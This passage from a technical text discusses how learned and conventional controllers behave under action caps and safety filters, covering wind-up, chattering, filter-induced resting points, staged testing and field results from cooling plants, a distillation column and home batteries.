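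On the small plant under a constant load of 3, the best allowed action is the cap at every temperature above the set point. A correction penalty can lower the requests there but can't improve the cooling, so any weight on it should be small. For a Gaussian policy, the clipped-action estimator is the safer change because it reduces the noise without altering the objective.

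## Detecting and relieving pressure on the bound

Under a load of 3, the cap of 4 is the best allowed action for the small plant at every temperature above the set point. A log in which every request exceeds the cap is therefore not evidence of a fault. Many well-run plants would produce similar logs. For example, a chiller controller rewarded only for saving energy has an incentive to run its water as warm as the limits permit. The theorem of Oh and colleagues also implies that a policy can be optimal in the filtered process while requesting unsafe actions at every step, provided the filter turns them into the right ones.

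Simulating an action slightly inside the bound shows whether the controller should be at the bound. On the small plant, executing 3.5 instead of 4 raises the next temperature by a quarter of a degree, so the cap is the right setting. The earlier policy that stopped at (1.9, 4.1) fails this test because lowering both settings would reduce its cost.

### What a growing correction reveals

As the capped plant warms to 10 degrees, the request rises from 6 to 16 and the correction from 2 to 12, while the executed action stays the same. These increases show that the plant is moving away from its set point and the policy is responding.

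The correction is a poor measure of how much cooling is missing. At 10 degrees it is 12 units, but raising the cap by 2 units would be enough to return the plant to its set point, though slowly. The other 10 units are the policy's reaction to heat that has already built up, and a steeper policy would react more strongly to the same heat. The rule 6 + 1.8x outputs 24 units at 10 degrees, and the plant still gets 4. Comparing the corrections of two policies is therefore an unreliable way to judge which one the cap impairs more.

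The operator can still use the correction to predict what lifting the cap will do. If the operator lifts it at x = 10, the executed action jumps from 4 to 16 in one step, and the temperature falls to 4 and then 1.6. The small plant recovers well, but real equipment may not tolerate a fourfold jump, and several chillers starting together may overload their supply.

Raising the cap gradually makes the jump smaller. If the operator raises it by 1 unit per step, the executed action goes through 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 before the request drops below the cap. The temperature takes seven steps to come within a degree of the set point, compared with three after a sudden release, but the largest change in cooling between consecutive steps is about 2 units instead of 12.

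### Wind-up

The policy 6 + x has no memory, so its request depends only on the present temperature. Many controllers also keep a running sum of past errors. If the small plant's load rose permanently to 3.5, the policy 6 + x would leave it 0.83 degrees too warm. Adding a memory z removes this offset:

u = 6 + x + 0.1z, where z is the sum of all earlier values of x

While the plant is too warm, z grows and so does the controller's cooling command. At a load of 3.5, z settles at 10, which contributes the missing unit, and x returns to zero.

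Under a cap, the plant stays warm whatever the controller requests, so this memory, z, keeps growing. After 20 capped steps, z is about 112 and adds 11.2 units to the request. Engineers call this growth *wind-up*.

The memory is hard to detect from the early corrections. The correction grows by exactly 1 unit per step with the memory, while without it the growth slows as the temperature levels off.

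| Capped steps | Correction without memory | Correction with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 22 |

If the operator lifts the cap after these 20 steps, at 8.8 degrees, the controller with memory requests 26 units and gets 20, the most the equipment can supply.

| Steps after release | Temperature without memory | Temperature with memory | Executed cooling with memory |
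|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.4 | -5.7 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | -8.4 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | -9.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | -5.9 | 6.0 |

Two steps after release, the plant is 5.7 degrees too cold and still gets twice the cooling that would hold the set point. It takes 27 steps to settle within a degree of the set point. Once z has grown, the overshoot is unavoidable, because at a load of 3 z has to return to zero and it can only fall while x is negative. The temperatures after release must therefore add up to -112.

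Wind-up can do damage while the cap is still in force. Suppose that after the same 20 steps the load drops to 1 and the cap stays at 4. Full cooling is right for six more steps, until the plant reaches its set point. After that, 2 units would be enough, but the request is still 20 and falls by only 1 per step. When it finally reaches 4, the plant is 8 degrees too cold. The executed action was 4 throughout, so a reader could not tell from a log of executed actions alone when full cooling stopped being justified.

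Raising the cap gradually does not cure wind-up, because z goes on growing while the plant is warm. The memory itself has to change.

### Anti-windup

*Back-calculation* feeds past corrections into the request. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, describe it for PID controllers, the standard industrial type, whose output combines the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. With their method, the small plant's controller becomes

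u = 6 + x + 0.1z + ρs, where s is the sum of all earlier values of (executed - requested)

While the cap reduces the requests, s is negative and offsets the growth of z. Under the cap, the request changes from one step to the next by

1 - ρ × (requested - executed)

With ρ = 0, the request grows by 1 unit per step indefinitely, but if ρ is positive, the growth stops when the correction reaches 1/ρ.

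*Conditional integration* stops z from growing while the request is beyond the limit. It should block only additions that would push the request further out. If it also blocked reductions, a memory that was already too large could never unwind. On the small plant, the first request is 6, which already exceeds the cap, so z stays at zero until release.

The table compares these methods when the operator lifts the cap after 20 steps.

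| Method | Request at release | Lowest temperature afterwards | Steps to settle within a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | -9.2 | 27 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 0.1 | 13.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Conditional integration | 14.8 | -1.0 | 2 |

Too large a ρ also slows recovery. With ρ at 0.5, the controller requests only 6 units at release, which is enough to hold a plant already at its set point but cools one at 8.8 degrees very slowly. As Lawrence and colleagues describe, a larger ρ brings the request back inside its limits faster here too, but the temperature may take longer to recover.

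Lawrence and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune ρ together with the three PID gains. They treated the controller as a small neural network with these four parameters as its weights, followed by clipping, so training could start from gains that already worked on the plant. They trained a deep network as the critic. In most simulated episodes, they raised the set point from 1 to 1.5 and then returned it to 1. In a tenth of episodes, they raised it to 3 instead so that the input would reach its limit. Without such episodes, s would stay at zero and ρ would have no effect for the algorithm to learn from.

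Steps at the limit also give the algorithm no direct information about ρ, because clipping makes the gradient zero there. The learning signal comes from the steps after the request has returned to its range, while s still holds the earlier corrections. Tuning anti-windup this way therefore requires training runs in which the request reaches the limit and then returns to its range. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites this work and also tunes PID controllers by learning.

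### Which past action a recurrent policy should receive

A *recurrent policy* is a neural network that carries an internal state from step to step. It can wind up even without an explicit sum of errors. Such networks often receive their own previous action as an input, and designers have to decide whether to feed back the requested or the executed action.

Suppose a policy estimates the small plant's load from the last step and then requests twice the estimate plus x:

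estimated load = x' - 0.9x + 0.5 × (previous action)

Under the cap, the plant warms from 0 to 1 in the first step. If the policy receives the executed value of 4 units, it estimates the heat load as 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct. If it receives the requested value of 6, it estimates 1 + 3 = 4, because it counts the missing cooling as extra heat. It then requests 9 units, and its next two estimates are 5.5 and 7.5. Each request that the cap reduces raises the load estimate, which raises the next request.

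The executed action is therefore the better input for a frozen policy that trained without a bound. The requested and executed actions were always the same in training, so using the executed action preserves the relation between action and effect that the network learned. A policy that trains under a changing bound can use both actions, because a difference between them shows that a bound is active. The controller of Lawrence and colleagues receives the sum of these differences through s. A policy that receives only its requested actions can learn how the plant responds under one bound, but what it learned will be wrong once the bound changes.

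### Chattering

Wind-up produces a steady executed action under the cap and a violent one afterwards, whereas chattering happens while the bound is in force. On the small plant, suppose the temperature must stay at or below 2 and an energy-saving policy always requests 3 units. The safety layer executes a fallback of 10 units whenever the request would take the next temperature above 2. Starting from the set point, the executed actions are 3, 10, 3, 10, 3, 3, 10, and the temperature swings between about -1.2 and 1.9. Each fallback moves the plant well away from the limit, so the layer allows the policy's next request, which moves the plant back toward the limit.

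Projection avoids this on the small plant. It executes 3, then 4.7, then 5.6 at every step after that, which holds the temperature at exactly 2. The correction is permanent, but nothing oscillates. Plants with momentum are harder to hold at a limit, because a filter that makes the smallest correction now may have to make a much larger one soon afterwards.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, changed what a predictive filter minimises. Instead of the present correction alone, their filter minimises a weighted sum over the next M steps:

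Σ w(j) ‖π(x_j) - v_j‖², for j from 0 to M - 1

Here v_j are the planned actions, x_j the predicted states and w(j) the weights, set to 0.85^j. The filter finds the policy's future requests π(x_j) by running the policy on its own model of the plant. It then intervenes earlier and more gently, because a small correction now can prevent a large one later. The constraints are the same as before, so the safety guarantee carries over. This requires access to the policy, so the filter can't do it for a human operator.

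The filter was tested on a Crazyflie drone. A conventional linear controller commanded the drone to fly back and forth over 1.5 metres in each direction, while its position limits allowed only 0.75 metres. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| Filter | Steps corrected | Total size of corrections | Largest correction | Input rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.3 |
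| One step, with a penalty on input changes | 299 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 15.9 |
| M = 2 | 81 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| M = 5 | 175 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 13.7 |
| M = 10 | 194 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.2 |

With M = 10, the oscillation near the position limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, but the share of steps the filter corrected rose from 15% to 39%. Choosing a filter only by the lowest share of corrected steps would therefore select the one that chatters most. The penalty on input changes also smoothed the flight, but it corrected 60% of the steps because it changes rapid requests even when they are safe. In a simulated cart-pole task, the longer horizon reduced chattering for two learned policies and a linear controller.

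Chattering can also invalidate the safety guarantee. Engineers usually fit the filter's model to data with slower input changes, so its error limits may not hold when the input switches at every step. A better model alone does not stop chattering, since the simulated cart chattered even with a very accurate one. Looking ten steps ahead reduced chattering but increased the solver's time by about 60%. Retraining under the filter with a correction penalty also reduces chattering, as it did in the figure-of-eight flights.

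### Resting points that the filter creates

A safety filter can also bring the plant to rest in the wrong place. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated this with an object whose velocity is the action. The goal is the point (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce

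3x1² + 0.5x2²

so it moves in the direction (-6x1, -x2). A barrier function keeps the object out of the circle.

At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the controller directs the object straight down. The filter removes the whole movement and the object stops. If a small disturbance moves the object a distance s to the right, the controller pulls it back towards the centre line with strength 6s. The controller's downward pull also moves it outwards along the sloping edge, but only with strength 3s, so the object returns to the top. If the sideways pull were weaker than 3s, the object would slide round the obstacle and reach the goal. In the paper's simulation, even an object that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

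The program of Reis and colleagues includes a requirement to approach the goal, which is relaxed when it conflicts with safety. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, examined the more common arrangement, in which the controller alone would reach its goal from anywhere and the filter changes its output only as much as safety requires. They prove that every resting point the filter adds lies on the edge of the allowed region. In the simplest case, the controller pushes straight out of the region at that point and the filter's correction cancels the push. The point's location doesn't depend on the choice of barrier function or on how fast the filter lets the margin shrink, so adjusting these settings won't remove it.

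For a plant with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, they also show that the number of new resting points is odd, provided they are isolated, so there is always at least one. The best an engineer can achieve is a single unstable resting point, which the plant reaches only from exceptional starting states. In one of their examples with an irregular obstacle, a stable unwanted resting point exists whichever stabilising controller the engineer picks.

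A safety filter can add a resting point even without obstacles. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a test for this in a linear plant with one linear limit on its state. For a plant with a single input, the test amounts to comparing the input's immediate and long-run effects on the limited quantity while the controller is running. If the two effects have opposite signs, the filter adds a resting point. Boilers can respond this way, because cold feedwater first lowers the water level in the drum and later raises it. The small cooling plant passes the test, since more cooling lowers its temperature both immediately and in the long run.

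*Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) shows that when a filter enforces several limits, each new resting point lies on the limits that are active there, which narrows the search for these points. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) summarises earlier results in which a filter made a stable plant cycle forever or diverge instead of coming to rest.

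The remedies change the controller along with the filter. Reis and colleagues let their program rotate the direction of the strong pull as the object nears the obstacle, which removed the trap in simulation. Their proof requires independent control over every state variable. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) proposes another modified program for a wider class of plants. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), Chen, Mestres and colleagues simulate the filtered plant from many starting states and adjust the controller's gains, the filter's distance weights and its barrier slope together. The method removed stable unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle tasks and kept the unfiltered controller stable during tuning. It covers linear controllers on linear plants, so an engineer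 with a neural policy has to rely on simulation from many starting states.

### Policies that act at their limits without a cap

Some policies often act at their limits even without an added cap. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained policies on standard simulated robots and found that many mostly used the largest or smallest possible actions. They then replaced the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only these two extremes for each control variable. With four quite different learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally did about as well as the originals.

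Optimal control theory explains why. In continuous time, if the action enters the plant's equations linearly, the best action a between -1 and 1 maximises

ka - c(a)

where k is the future benefit of one more unit of action and c(a) is the cost of acting. If acting is free, the expression is a straight line in a, and the maximum is at one end of the range unless k is zero. If the cost is a², the best action is k/2 whenever that lies within the range. Many benchmark tasks charge nothing for actions. The small plant's reward doesn't either, but its steps are long enough for a moderate action to reach the set point at once, so its best policy stays away from the limits near the set point.

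Action penalties reduce the use of extreme actions but have side effects. When rewards were rare, Seyde and colleagues found that Gaussian policies trained with an action penalty learned to do almost nothing, because the penalty discouraged exploration. On a running four-legged robot, action penalties lowered the score on the original task.

The reward is only one reason a policy pushes toward its limits. The later experiments by He and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, traced part of this behavior to the entropy bonus and to clipped Gaussian policies. Before adding a cap, an engineer should therefore record how often the policy reaches the equipment's own limits, and then attribute only the increase to the cap.

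### Reading the measures together

Four measures from the log are enough for a first diagnosis. For the *share of steps corrected*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted a step as corrected if the correction was at least a tenth of the executed action, which excludes solver noise. The *mean correction* should come with its trend over time. The *rate of change of the executed action* in the drone experiments is the square root of a sum over all steps, so it grows with the length of the log. An average change per step is easier to compare between periods. *Recovery time* is the number of steps after release until the plant settles near its set point.

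| Share of steps corrected | Mean correction and trend | Rate of change of executed action | Recovery after release | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Follows the plant's state, then levels off | Low | Short | The best allowed action is on the bound | Leave the policy alone; raise the cap or cut the load, and release gradually |
| High | Keeps growing after the plant has come to rest | Low until release | Long, with overshoot | Wind-up | Anti-windup; give a recurrent policy its executed action |
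| High | Grows from one policy update to the next in the same states | Low | Varies | Learning pushes requests outwards | Correction penalty or a corrected gradient |
| Moderate | Large corrections alternate with none | High | Usually short | Chattering | Longer filter horizon; train under the filter |
| Every step once the plant stops | Constant, though the goal is reachable | Zero | The plant resumes its path | Resting point made by the filter | Change the controller or the filter's distance weights |
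| High at the equipment's limits before any cap | Changes little when the cap arrives | Often high | Short | The reward or the exploration method favours extreme actions | Charge for actions; measure entropy on executed actions |

The first three causes can look alike in a short log, but replaying logged states through the policy separates them. On the small plant after 20 capped steps, the controller requests 26 units with its memory intact and 14.8 at the same temperature with its memory cleared, so 11.2 units come from wind-up. If a saved copy of last month's policy requests less than today's in the same state and with the same memory, the difference comes from learning. The rest is the policy's ordinary response to a plant that is too warm.

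Engineers need a different check to tell whether the filter created a resting point, because a plant that lacks capacity also comes to rest with a constant correction. They can run a planner from the resting point under the same limits to see whether the goal can be reached. The planner will find a way round for the object on top of the obstacle, but no route exists for the small plant at 10 degrees with a cap of 4 and a load of 3.

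## Testing a bounded controller, and the evidence from plants

An engineer can test a bounded controller on old logs, then in a simulator, then alongside the running plant, and finally by letting it control the plant. Each test costs more than the one before and can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss. All four should use the clipping or projection code that will run on site.

### Replaying logged states

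In a replay, software feeds recorded states through the policy and the bound and stores the action from each, without predicting what would have happened next. This takes minutes and exposes mistakes such as a cap in the wrong units or a solver that fails in certain states. Luo and colleagues discovered only during live control that some of their limits conflicted or were too strict. They could have found these problems earlier by checking the old controller's logs against the list of limits.

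On the small plant at a load of 3, the log recorded without a cap consists mostly of states near the set point, where a cap of 4 makes a correction of 2. Replaying the log predicts this first correction but not its growth to 12, because the logged temperatures come from a plant without the cap.

### Simulating several caps and loads

In a closed-loop simulation, each executed action determines the next state. The table gives the temperature, relative to the set point, at which the small plant settles under the policy u = 6 + x.

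| Load | Cap 4 | Cap 5 | Cap 6 | No added cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | -1.7 | -1.7 | -1.7 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.8 |

At a load of 2, a cap of 4 is just enough to remove the incoming heat, so the controller passes a test at this load. The cap even appears to improve control, because the policy suits a load of 3 and, without the cap, cools too much and leaves the plant 1.7 degrees below its set point. At a load of 3, the same policy with the same cap leaves the plant 10 degrees too warm.

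This does not show up in the test at a load of 2. The tests should therefore include loads above and below the load at which the cap equals the required cooling, as well as the highest load on record. They also have to run long enough to show the plant's rise, which takes 22 steps to get nine-tenths of the way at a load of 3.

Measuring only the final temperature can miss a slow recovery. If the plant starts 2 degrees too warm at a load of 2, it takes seven steps under the cap to come within a degree of the set point. Without the cap, it reaches the set point in one step.

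A simulator can't reveal an error that it shares with the safety layer. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested controllers on replicas of the electrical installations of four houses. Their safety layer limited the power each house exchanged with the grid, but its formula included only active power. The test loads also drew a lot of reactive power, which adds to the current without doing useful work, and the main circuit breaker of one house blew. A simulator built on the same formula would have shown the house within its limit. Halfway through the experiment, the team rewrote the limit to include reactive power.

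Simulators that learn from data need a separate check that they respond to actions. Luo and colleagues had no detailed simulator, but their learned energy predictor needed the same check. They collected a few dozen relationships that cooling experts expected and the logs supported, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses at low load. They then changed one setting at a time and compared the predictor's response with the expected one. They combined the results into a score, which became their main criterion for deploying a new model, even if the model with the better score had a larger ordinary prediction error.

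Other limits matter only in conditions that a normal simulation never reaches. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, designed a safety layer for a small power network with batteries. The layer keeps enough energy stored for the network to survive for a set time without any outside connections. A simulation without an outage can show the cost of this reserve but not its benefit, so the test has to include outages.

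### Comparing controllers under the same bound

Comparing four cases helps separate the effect of the bound from that of the controller: the original policy without the bound, the same policy with it, a policy retrained under it, and a conventional controller that obeys the same bound. On the small plant at a constant load of 3, the last three may all perform equally badly because none can do better than request full cooling. The comparison therefore has to be run under conditions where the controllers have a choice of useful actions.

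The earlier example in which the load rises from 1 to 3 for two steps provides such conditions. The retrained policy there cools one step before the peak. The conventional controller for comparison can be a thermostat that gives 2 units of cooling at or below the set point and 4 units above it.

| Controller | Cap | Sum of squared temperature errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | none | 0 |
| Original policy | 4 | 5.3 |
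| Retrained policy | 4 | 2.4 |
| Thermostat | 4 | 16.6 |

The cap worsens the original policy's result by 5.3, and retraining recovers 2.9 of that. Even without retraining, the capped policy does much better than the thermostat, so these results don't support going back to the thermostat.

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) makes a similar comparison for a simulated office space in Pittsburgh. The learned policy set the temperature of the heating water, between 20 and 65 °C, and a projection kept the predicted room temperature between 21.9 and 25.5 °C during occupied hours. The policy first learned to imitate a conventional controller, and the paper then compares versions of the policy over one winter.

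| Controller | Heating demand, as published | Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 35,792 | 9.71% |
| Frozen policy with projection | 37,938 | 8.55% |
| Retrained, gradient ignores the projection | 36,068 | 9.18% |
| Retrained, gradient passes through the projection | 33,271 | 9.68% |

The best retrained version used 12% less heat than the frozen one. The gap between the two retrained versions is less certain, because each varied by about 2,000 between training runs. The frozen policy used more heat than the conventional controller it had imitated, probably because the projection made it warm the rooms before people arrived. The conventional controller had no projection to hold it to the same bound, and it left the rooms too cold in the mornings. The results don't include a frozen policy without the projection, so readers can't work out how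 much the projection alone added to heat use. They also don't include the share of steps that the projection corrected.

On some cold mornings, even the projected policy missed the comfort range, because full heating for the whole three-hour planning period was not enough. The small plant had the same problem with cooling at a load of 3.

The same paper applies its method to solar inverters on a simulated network with 37 connection points. The policy sets active and reactive power every second, and the paper reports that the method enforced the voltage limits.

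### Applying and releasing the cap

A controller can pass every test under a constant cap and fail when the cap changes. The simulation should therefore apply the cap, hold it for different lengths of time and release it at different loads. Some of the holds need to be long, because wind-up takes time to develop and the downward-bending network described earlier recovers from a brief cap.

Lifting the cap also exposes the false pass at a load of 2. With the cap in place, the policy requests 6 units, but the small plant receives only 4 and stays exactly at its set point. When the operator lifts the cap, which had been correcting a fault in the policy, the plant receives all 6 units and drifts to 1.7 degrees below the set point.

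Simulated releases tend to be simpler than real ones. Operators may raise several limits within an hour, restart a chiller at the same time, or take manual control for a while before handing it back to the policy. Test scenarios drawn from the site's maintenance records are more useful than a single step from one cap to another.

### Running in shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the policy and its bound receive live measurements and compute actions, but the existing controller still runs the plant. This lets the engineer check the whole data path, including the late, missing and mislabelled measurements that a simulation leaves out.

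Such faults can be expensive. In the experiment by Ruddick and colleagues, a predictive controller cost €172.8 to run, compared with €157.8 in simulation. A metering failure had left a gap in the data, and the software put the remaining readings in the wrong order. The controller then forecast solar power at midnight and charged a car too fast. Because of another error, it missed a car that arrived at the start of the test day. When the team reproduced three such errors in the simulator, the simulated cost rose to €165. Shadow operation could have revealed the faulty solar forecast before it affected the cost.

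Shadow mode shares replay's main weakness, because the existing controller determines which states occur. It also causes a problem for controllers with memory. Suppose the existing controller holds the small plant at half a degree above its set point while the new controller, u = 6 + x + 0.1z, runs in shadow for 200 steps. The new controller's sum of errors, z, grows to 100 even though its requests have no effect on the plant. If it then takes control, its first request is 16.5 units instead of the 6.5 it would be with z at zero. The engineer should reset the memory at the handover or keep it consistent with the actions the plant actually receives.

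Some plants add a stage in which people carry out the controller's recommendations. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes this at a chemical plant in Japan, where operators typed the valve settings from a learned controller into the plant's control system. Unlike shadow mode, this shows how the plant responds to the new actions, but only to those an operator was willing to enter. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data-centre operators found that carrying out recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision.

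### Going live with stop criteria

Before the controller takes over, the team has to decide what will end the trial and what happens after that. Suppose the small plant must not exceed 2 degrees, with a load of 3 and a cap of 4. The next temperature is 0.9x + 1, which exceeds 2 when the current temperature x is above 1.11. The trigger should therefore be set at about 1.1 degrees, because a trigger at 2 degrees would act too late.

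Switching to another controller under the same cap wouldn't stop the warming, so the fallback plan also has to raise the cap or reduce the load. Someone on duty must have the authority to do either. Other sensible triggers for the fallback are a load above the tested range, a missing measurement, repeated solver failures and a correction that keeps growing after the temperature has levelled off.

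A live trial covers only the conditions that occur during it. Each of Luo and colleagues' trials lasted three months between the cooler and warmer seasons, which gave them varied weather but not a full year. Sensors can also change after a trial. Sometimes a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one used to check the 45 °F limit, and the controller had learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. After a recalibration, that setting would exceed the limit by 2 °F, and a frozen policy would keep requesting it.

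A policy that keeps learning also changes after the tests, so every new version needs at least the replay, the sensitivity checks and a short set of simulations before it controls the plant.

### What operating plants report

Google's data-centre controller received a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could end automatic control at any time, and a violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. They also say that the designers deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, which sacrificed some energy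 savings, and planned to widen it. They don't say how often either set of limits changed or blocked an action.

It is unclear from the account whether this was reinforcement learning in the strict sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their own core algorithm as similar to Google's, which supports the label but doesn't prove it.

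The same survey includes the trials by Luo and colleagues, but classes them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Their learned controller used 9% less energy than the existing rules at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. The comparison was fair because engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings. All 83 limits on actions and measured quantities applied throughout. An operator had to enable the learned controller with a switch, and both the research team and Trane, the company that provided the building-management system, could turn it off. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller violated a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action.

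Luo and colleagues don't say how often these events occurred or how often the building's own safety checks made corrections, but they report that the learned controller kept the measured quantities within their limits about as often as the rules did. The controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads. They attribute this to equipment running near its maximum capacity, which leaves the controller fewer choices. Of all the plant results, this comes closest to showing how much a limit reduces savings, but the limits were those of the equipment, and the weather changed at the same time.

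The Japanese plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, and uses a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa. The controller operates two valves on a distillation column. Staff had previously set these valves by hand because conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady. After training in a simulator and the stage with manual entry, the controller ran the column directly for 35 days in early 2022. A revised version followed that April, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of operation.

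The controller keeps the liquid level within about 5% of its target, according to Yokogawa's later account. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and operators can stop the controller and return to normal operation. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they should stop it, because the valves were moving in ways they hadn't expected. Neither document reports how often anyone stopped it, what limits applied to the valves, or how often those limits acted. Steam use fell by 40%, and Jotup's copy of the announcement, *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, gives conventional manual control as the baseline. These figures come from the supplier and customer, and no trial design has been published.

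| System | Who could override | How often limits acted | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Site operators, at any time | Not given | 12% rising to about 30% better than the historical baseline |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Building operator, Trane and the research team | Not given | 9% and 13% less energy than tuned rules |
| ENEOS distillation column | Plant operators | Not given | 40% less steam than manual control |

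### A safety layer on real hardware

Ruddick and colleagues' house experiment is much more informative about the safety layer. Four controllers took turns in the four houses for 48 days: a learned one that was still training, a set of simple rules, a predictive controller and a decision tree. Each set the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes. The same safety layer checked their requests every 5 seconds and projected them onto the range allowed by a 9.2 kW grid limit. If a request was very far outside that range, the layer fell back on a simple battery rule. The paper doesn't describe a manual override of the layer.

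| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy beyond the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, still training | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Predictive | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |

The simple rules triggered the safety layer most often, ahead of the learned controller. They emptied the battery early in the evening, and the experiment required it to be full at 15:00 the next day. If a car was charging while the battery recharged, the combined demand exceeded the limit. The learned controller learned to do the same. The test schedule therefore caused some of these corrections, and the frequent corrections of the rules had nothing to do with learning.

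The safety layer reduced overloads but didn't prevent them all. Two batteries stopped at 5% charge, and one of these had already lost 500 watts at 10%. Another could not resume discharging below 10% until it had recharged. The manufacturers' documentation mentioned none of these limits, so the layer's calculations sometimes included battery power that wasn't available. Measurements from different devices also arrived at slightly different times. The layer's solver worked in 99.97% of its runs, failing in about 250 of the roughly 829,000 runs for each controller.

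These results are a reason for caution about designs such as *STEMS* (2025), which checks a building's battery charge and total power before executing an action. The paper describes the outcome as mathematically guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the battery model is.

The learned controller had only 12 days in each house, continued to explore, and had a reward that left out the charge for peak power, so its extra cost of about 25% can't be attributed to the safety layer. In an earlier simulation by Ceusters and others, which Ruddick and colleagues cite, a learned controller needed about 19 weeks to reach 95% of a predictive controller's performance and two years to match it. All four controllers in the house experiment ran with the layer, so it didn't measure what any of them would have cost without it.

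### Why savings don't measure the effect of the limits

The same gap runs through all the plant reports. Write C(k, b) for the cost of running controller k under bound b. A reported saving is

C(old controller, its own limits) - C(learned controller, b)

while the cost of the bound to the learned controller is

C(learned controller, b) - C(learned controller, looser bound)

The first expression has no term for the learned controller under a looser bound, so the saving can be large even when the limit makes that controller perform much worse. In the example with the brief peak, the capped policy had 68% less error than the thermostat, but without the cap the reduction would have been 100%. The cap doesn't affect the thermostat, which never requests more than 4 units.

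Comparing Google's two systems doesn't show how much a narrower operating range reduces savings either. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% for the earlier system, in which managers decided on each recommendation. The difference from the later system's 30% can't be attributed simply to a narrower operating range, because people carried out the earlier system's actions, the later system had been running for only nine months and was still improving, and the two figures may rest on different baselines.

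A trial that measures the effect of a limit has to vary the limit and keep the controller the same:

1. Choose two bounds that have both passed the simulations for the expected loads. On the small plant at loads up to 3, these could be caps of 6 and 8. If no looser bound is safe, only a simulation can answer the question.
2. Freeze the policy for the duration of the trial. If it has to go on learning, keep a separate copy for each bound and train each copy only on its own data. With a single copy, the days under one bound would affect the policy's behaviour under the other.
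3. Assign the bounds to days at random, within pairs of days with similar forecasts. Luo and colleagues alternated their two controllers daily and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load.
4. Leave the settling period after each change out of the energy comparison, as they did with the first two hours, but keep it in the safety record. Faults caused by releasing a limit appear in exactly those hours.
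5. Count the hours under the fallback controller towards the bound that was assigned that day. Otherwise a bound that often forces a shutdown loses its worst hours and looks better than it is.
6. Run the conventional controller under both bounds as well. If it loses as much as the learned one, the limit is expensive for the plant whoever controls it.

Ruddick and colleagues checked whether such a schedule was fair by calculating the total cost with a perfect-foresight controller on each tested controller's set of days and houses. The totals ranged only from €137.9 to €139.5, so no controller had much easier days than the others.

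The trial also has to be long enough to detect the effect. Suppose the tighter bound raises daily energy use by 3%, and energy use on days with similar weather and load has a standard deviation of 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level then requires about 44 days under each bound, or three months in all. If the standard deviation is 10%, the trial takes nearly a year. The looser cap must also make a difference on enough of those days. With caps of 6 and 8 and a load that stays below 3, the small plant would settle at the same temperature under both, and the trial would show almost no effect however long it ran.
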